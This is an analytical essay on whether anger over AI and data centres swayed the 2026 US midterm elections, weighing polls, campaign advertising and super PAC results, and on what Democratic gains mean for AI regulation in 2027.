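Commentators quickly called the result a revolt against the industry. In the TIME article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) argued that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) named data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" as three of the biggest losers. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

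Industry groups disagreed even before the vote, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They argued that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety campaigners were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since each will use it to persuade politicians in the next election.

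Hashim took a position between the two. Four days before the election, he predicted that no candidate would be able to say credibly that they had won or lost because of AI. He thought AI mattered because it fed into larger worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner and Huddleston, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and its effect on policy. The distinction is useful because the evidence is strong on the campaign but much weaker on voters' decisions.

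AI was prominent in the campaign. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor count quoted by Merchant. The party's campaign committee published suggested messages for outside groups, and in almost half of the main battleground House races these mentioned AI or data centres. Many accused Republicans of backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. Campaigns pay for messages they think will work, so this is good evidence that strategists expected these to work. But strategists can be wrong, and Democrats also used data centres as an example in arguments about prices, which would have been a major theme anyway.

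Polls seem to conflict on how much AI matters to voters. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. But *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

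The gap comes largely from how the polls asked their questions. The first two allowed one answer, so a voter who cared mostly about prices and somewhat about AI counted only under prices. The third let people call many things important, and more of them chose corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. People also tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether a serious subject influenced them. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, reports that exit polls also found voters angry about prices, Iran and corruption, but still thinks that Democrats have a mandate to restrain the industry.

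Individual Republicans' results are a better test than polls of whether voters punished politicians for siding with the technology industry. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI, but that means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. Fortune's count of the closest races, which Stan reports, found that most Republicans supported by either network lost. If voters had been punishing support for the industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The numbers are small, and advertisements may not have told voters where a candidate stood on AI, but the pattern fits a vote against Trump's party better than a vote about AI.

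Carson reasonably argues that this standard is too strict. He says politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small part of the electorate, and gun safety and abortion have swung elections without being most people's main concern. A bloc of 1% of voters could swing a race decided by half a point. Nobody has yet shown that voters who cared most about AI decided any congressional race in 2026, and much of the evidence needed, such as surveys that follow the same voters over time, will take months to appear.

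The local measures and the congressional races are best explained separately. In the local measures, voters rejected data centres in Republican as well as Democratic places. In the congressional races, AI probably added a little to a Democratic victory driven mainly by prices and anger at the government. Congress can't infer from either result whether the public wants independent audits of frontier models, since hardly anyone voted on that.

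### What changes for AI law in 2027

Besides scheduling votes, Democrats will control congressional investigations from January, and in the Senate they can reject Trump's nominees. Greg Casar has said that they will call the heads of AI companies before Congress. Because Trump needs Congress to approve spending, they could also try to attach AI conditions to agency funding.

Congress may seriously consider ideas it used to dismiss. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect these to include bans on new data centres, liability for harm that AI causes, and a ban on superintelligence. But the new members won on very different platforms, Adam Hamilton as a religious moderate in Kansas and Abdul El-Sayed as a progressive in Michigan. One party insider told Irwin, "There is no plan." Some Democrats want a national halt to data centres, while others prefer agreements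 in which a developer pays for local benefits in return for permission to build.

Data centre policy may change sooner in the states, which oversee utilities and decide on tax breaks. Trump cannot veto a town's land-use rules. Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, though she may need the legislature's help to impose one. Local bans will have less effect on AI itself, because a developer blocked in one town can look for another. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected heavy spending on AI in 2027.

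The president keeps the veto and his control of the agencies that would enforce any new law. His policy on the most advanced models relies on companies' promises. On 29 September several technology executives, including Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to their own safeguards, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Franzen reports that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated some of the wording. The accord created no regulator. Democrats can question the companies about whether they are keeping its terms, but only a law could make those terms compulsory, and Trump could veto it. He can still use federal purchasing against a company, as he did with Anthropic. An appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's action in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

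Members of Congress may also be less afraid of the industry's money. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from lawmakers' belief that it could end their careers, and Brown's victory in Ohio weakened that belief. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But super PACs did better in the primaries, where fewer people vote and voters can't choose between candidates by party. The crypto industry, which funds Fairshake, put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and nearly two-thirds of it backed winners. A member in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary than from a general election, so the threat of a well-funded challenger could still influence votes on AI before 2028.
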